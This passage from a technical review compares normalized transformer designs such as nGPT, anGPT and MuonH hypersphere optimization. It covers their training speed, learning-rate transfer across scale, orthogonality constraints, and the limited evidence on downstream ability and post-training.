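if the state and the block's output are at right angles. For α = 0.25, this gives a length of 0.79, so the correction is to multiply by 1.26.

The correction is less accurate when the block's output and the hidden state are correlated. If their cosine is 0.6, the corrected state has a length of 1.17 instead of 1. anGPT still normalizes block outputs, queries and keys exactly, because training became unstable without any exact normalization. Its weight vectors can be shorter than 1, although they stayed close to that length in practice.

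anGPT learned 1.4 times as fast as the ordinary transformer with query-key normalization, and each step took less than 3% longer. Developers can absorb its constants into the weights after training, so the finished model should run as fast as an ordinary one. Across models with 32 million to 1 billion parameters, its loss fell at nearly the same rate with added computation as the ordinary model's. This suggests that the advantage stays roughly constant as models grow.

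anGPT is less convenient than nGPT for interpretability because its hidden states have only approximately equal lengths. Researchers would again have to measure a state's length to compute exact cosines or set a precise steering strength.

### Constraining only the weights

Hypersphere optimization, introduced earlier, fixes the norms of weight matrices and leaves the hidden states free. The best-known version, MuonH, comes from Wen and colleagues and builds on Muon, a popular alternative to Adam. Muon adjusts the update to each weight matrix so that it stretches all directions by about the same amount. MuonH then gives the update G a fixed size before applying it:

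Ĝ = C G / ‖G‖

W ← C (W − ηĜ) / ‖W − ηĜ‖

C is the initial Frobenius norm of the matrix W, and η is the learning rate. With η = 0.01, an update perpendicular to W turns it by about 0.57 degrees, regardless of how large the gradient or the matrix is.

This makes it easier to reuse a learning rate found on a small model, which saves expensive tuning. *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* derives or measures three rules for MuonH:

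- A wider model can use the same learning rate.
- A deeper model needs a rate divided by the square root of the increase in depth, so four times as many layers means half the rate.
- A longer run needs a rate proportional to the number of tokens raised to the power −0.32, so 16 times as many tokens means about 41% of the rate.

The rule for depth contradicts Wen and colleagues' claim that MuonH's learning rate transfers unchanged to deeper models. The rule for tokens is an empirical fit with no theory behind it. The study tuned one learning rate on a model with 208 million active parameters and used these rules to apply it to much larger models. At the largest scale, MuonH was 1.58 times as compute-efficient as a strong Muon baseline.

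The study also found that this advantage grew with scale, contrary to most other evidence. Franke and colleagues found nearly parallel scaling curves for anGPT and the ordinary transformer, as did Hägele and colleagues for their method, and nGPT's percentage advantage hardly changed from 2 to 30 billion parameters. The Muon baseline's settings may have transferred less well to large models, which would make the gap grow even if the constraint's own benefit didn't.

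### Is the sphere itself responsible?

If a normalization layer follows a weight matrix, multiplying the matrix by ten leaves the model's output unchanged, so it is puzzling that fixing its norm improves training. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain this in *HyperTransfer* through the effective learning rate, which is roughly the size of an update divided by the norm of the weights.

Yuan and colleagues proved that when the loss depends only on the directions of the weights, ordinary and fixed-norm optimizers can follow exactly the same path. Both must start from the same weights, make their updates in the same directions and have the same effective learning rate at every step. They tested this with Muon and MuonH. With their usual settings, Muon learned faster early on and MuonH overtook it near the end. When either optimizer's learning rates were converted to match the other's effective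 learning rates, it reproduced the other's loss curve almost perfectly. An adapted version of this conversion also worked well in a network where the norms do affect the output.

The same study found that common comparisons are biased because the same nominal learning-rate schedule changes the optimizers' effective rates by different amounts. When the nominal rate fell to 10% of its peak, MuonH's effective rate also fell to exactly 10%, but Muon's fell to 4.7% on average because the weights had grown. MuonH remained better after Yuan and colleagues matched these ratios, but Muon gained the same advantage when they gave it a suitable learning-rate schedule.

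Fixing the norm of the weights therefore seems to help mainly by controlling how fast their direction changes. An ordinary optimizer can achieve the same result, though the right schedule may be difficult to find without the constraint. nGPT also changes how hidden states combine with block outputs, and this equivalence doesn't cover that change. One test would be to use Yuan and colleagues' method to give an ordinary 30-billion-parameter model the effective learning rates of its nGPT counterpart. If most of the gap in loss disappeared, the training schedule would explain more of nGPT's advantage than its geometry does.

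### Learned magnitudes and perpendicular weights

Fixing a matrix's norm takes away some control over scale, which Hägele and colleagues restore with learned gains. Their method writes each entry of a weight matrix as

W_ij = r_i · Ŵ_ij · c_j

where Ŵ has a fixed norm, r_i is a gain for the row and c_j is a gain for the column. The gains have their own learning rate but don't let the matrix represent anything new. Even so, they lowered the loss, and separate gains for rows and columns worked better than one gain for the whole matrix. In one layer of a small model, the gains spread from about 0.1 to between 5 and 7. Like nGPT's scaling vectors, they suggest that models train better when they can learn magnitudes as well as directions.

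Without gains, the final loss was nearly the same whether Hägele and colleagues fixed the norm of each row, each column or the whole weight matrix. nGPT's stricter constraint on individual weight vectors may therefore lead to no higher loss than fixing the norm of the whole matrix.

In *Do Orthogonality Constraints Help Language-Model Training Beyond Sphere Optimization?*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also forced rows of the weight matrices to be at right angles to one another. This could appeal to interpretability researchers, because such rows don't respond to each other's directions. The table shows validation loss for three model sizes.

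| Constraint on the weights | 360 million | 1.3 billion | 3.1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (Muon) | 2.475 | 2.197 | 2.036 |
| Fixed norm for each matrix (MuonH) | 2.469 | 2.191 | 2.031 |
| Unit direction and learned length for each row | 2.462 | 2.184 | 2.024 |
| The same, with rows at right angles in groups of 32 | 2.467 | 2.186 | 2.025 |

Putting each row's direction on a sphere lowered the loss by 0.5% to 0.6%. Also forcing the rows within a group to be perpendicular didn't reliably lower it further, and with large groups it made the loss clearly worse. The rows were already close to perpendicular without this constraint. Within groups of 32, their average absolute cosine was 0.030, compared with 0.025 for random directions in 1,024 dimensions. Applying the constraint to small groups would therefore do little harm to the loss, but it would also change the rows very little.

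These gains look small next to nGPT's 3%, but the baselines differ. Hu and colleagues started from a tuned Muon model, whereas Loshchilov and Ginsburg compared nGPT with AdamW. Hägele and colleagues used both baselines for their mixture-of-experts models. To reach the same loss as AdamW, Muon alone needed 1.55 times less computation, and Muon with fixed norms and learned gains needed 2.01 times less. An unconstrained model might therefore get a good part of nGPT's saving by switching to Muon. nGPT's architecture may also combine well with Hägele and colleagues' version of Muon, since using them together gave the best result in the tests with 181 million parameters.

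The success of weight-only methods provides little evidence about interpretability, because these methods don't constrain the hidden states. In a MuonH model, the residual stream can still grow from layer to layer, and different tokens' hidden states can still have very different lengths. Learned gains also make the weight vectors' lengths unequal again. A researcher would need the same corrections for length as in an ordinary transformer.

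### Downstream ability, post-training and adoption

Normalized models had lower loss in nearly all of these comparisons, and their extra running time has fallen from 60% or 80% to less than 10%. Low-precision arithmetic could reduce it further, since earlier work found that nGPT tolerates 4-bit numbers well.

There is less evidence on what the models can do. The 2024 nGPT experiments included downstream tasks, but only for models with up to 1 billion parameters and against the weaker baseline. Loshchilov and Ginsburg report only losses for their larger models. Models with lower loss usually perform better, but models with equal loss can still differ in particular skills.

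Hägele and colleagues tested a mixture-of-experts model with 6.7 billion parameters on five benchmarks. Average accuracy was 45.2% with AdamW, 47.6% with Muon and 48.7% with their version of Muon. Their version scored highest on four of the five benchmarks, and all three models scored close to chance on the fifth. This supports fixed-norm weights, but not fixed-length hidden states.

Even less is known about post-training, the stage in which developers turn a text predictor into an assistant. Hu and colleagues compared ways of constraining the weights and found no clear difference in downstream accuracy after fine-tuning. Hägele and colleagues resumed training a 150-million-parameter model from a saved checkpoint and saw no instability. We can't tell from either experiment how a large nGPT responds to instruction tuning or reinforcement learning, which could change its feature directions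 as well as its abilities.

Adoption is also partial. Hägele and colleagues note that Nemotron-Flash, a family of small language models, keeps nGPT's unit-length weights but drops its other architectural changes. They also describe Deschenaux and Gulcehre's *Language Modeling with Hyperspherical Flows* (2026), which presents a model that generates text by moving token representations over a hypersphere using learned velocities. Researchers could study the whole path on the sphere, but the model generates text so differently that findings about its features might not apply to nGPT.

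Pretraining cost is no longer a strong reason for a developer interested in nGPT's geometry to avoid it, at least up to 30 billion parameters. It is less clear whether a fully normalized model remains as capable as an ordinary one after post-training.
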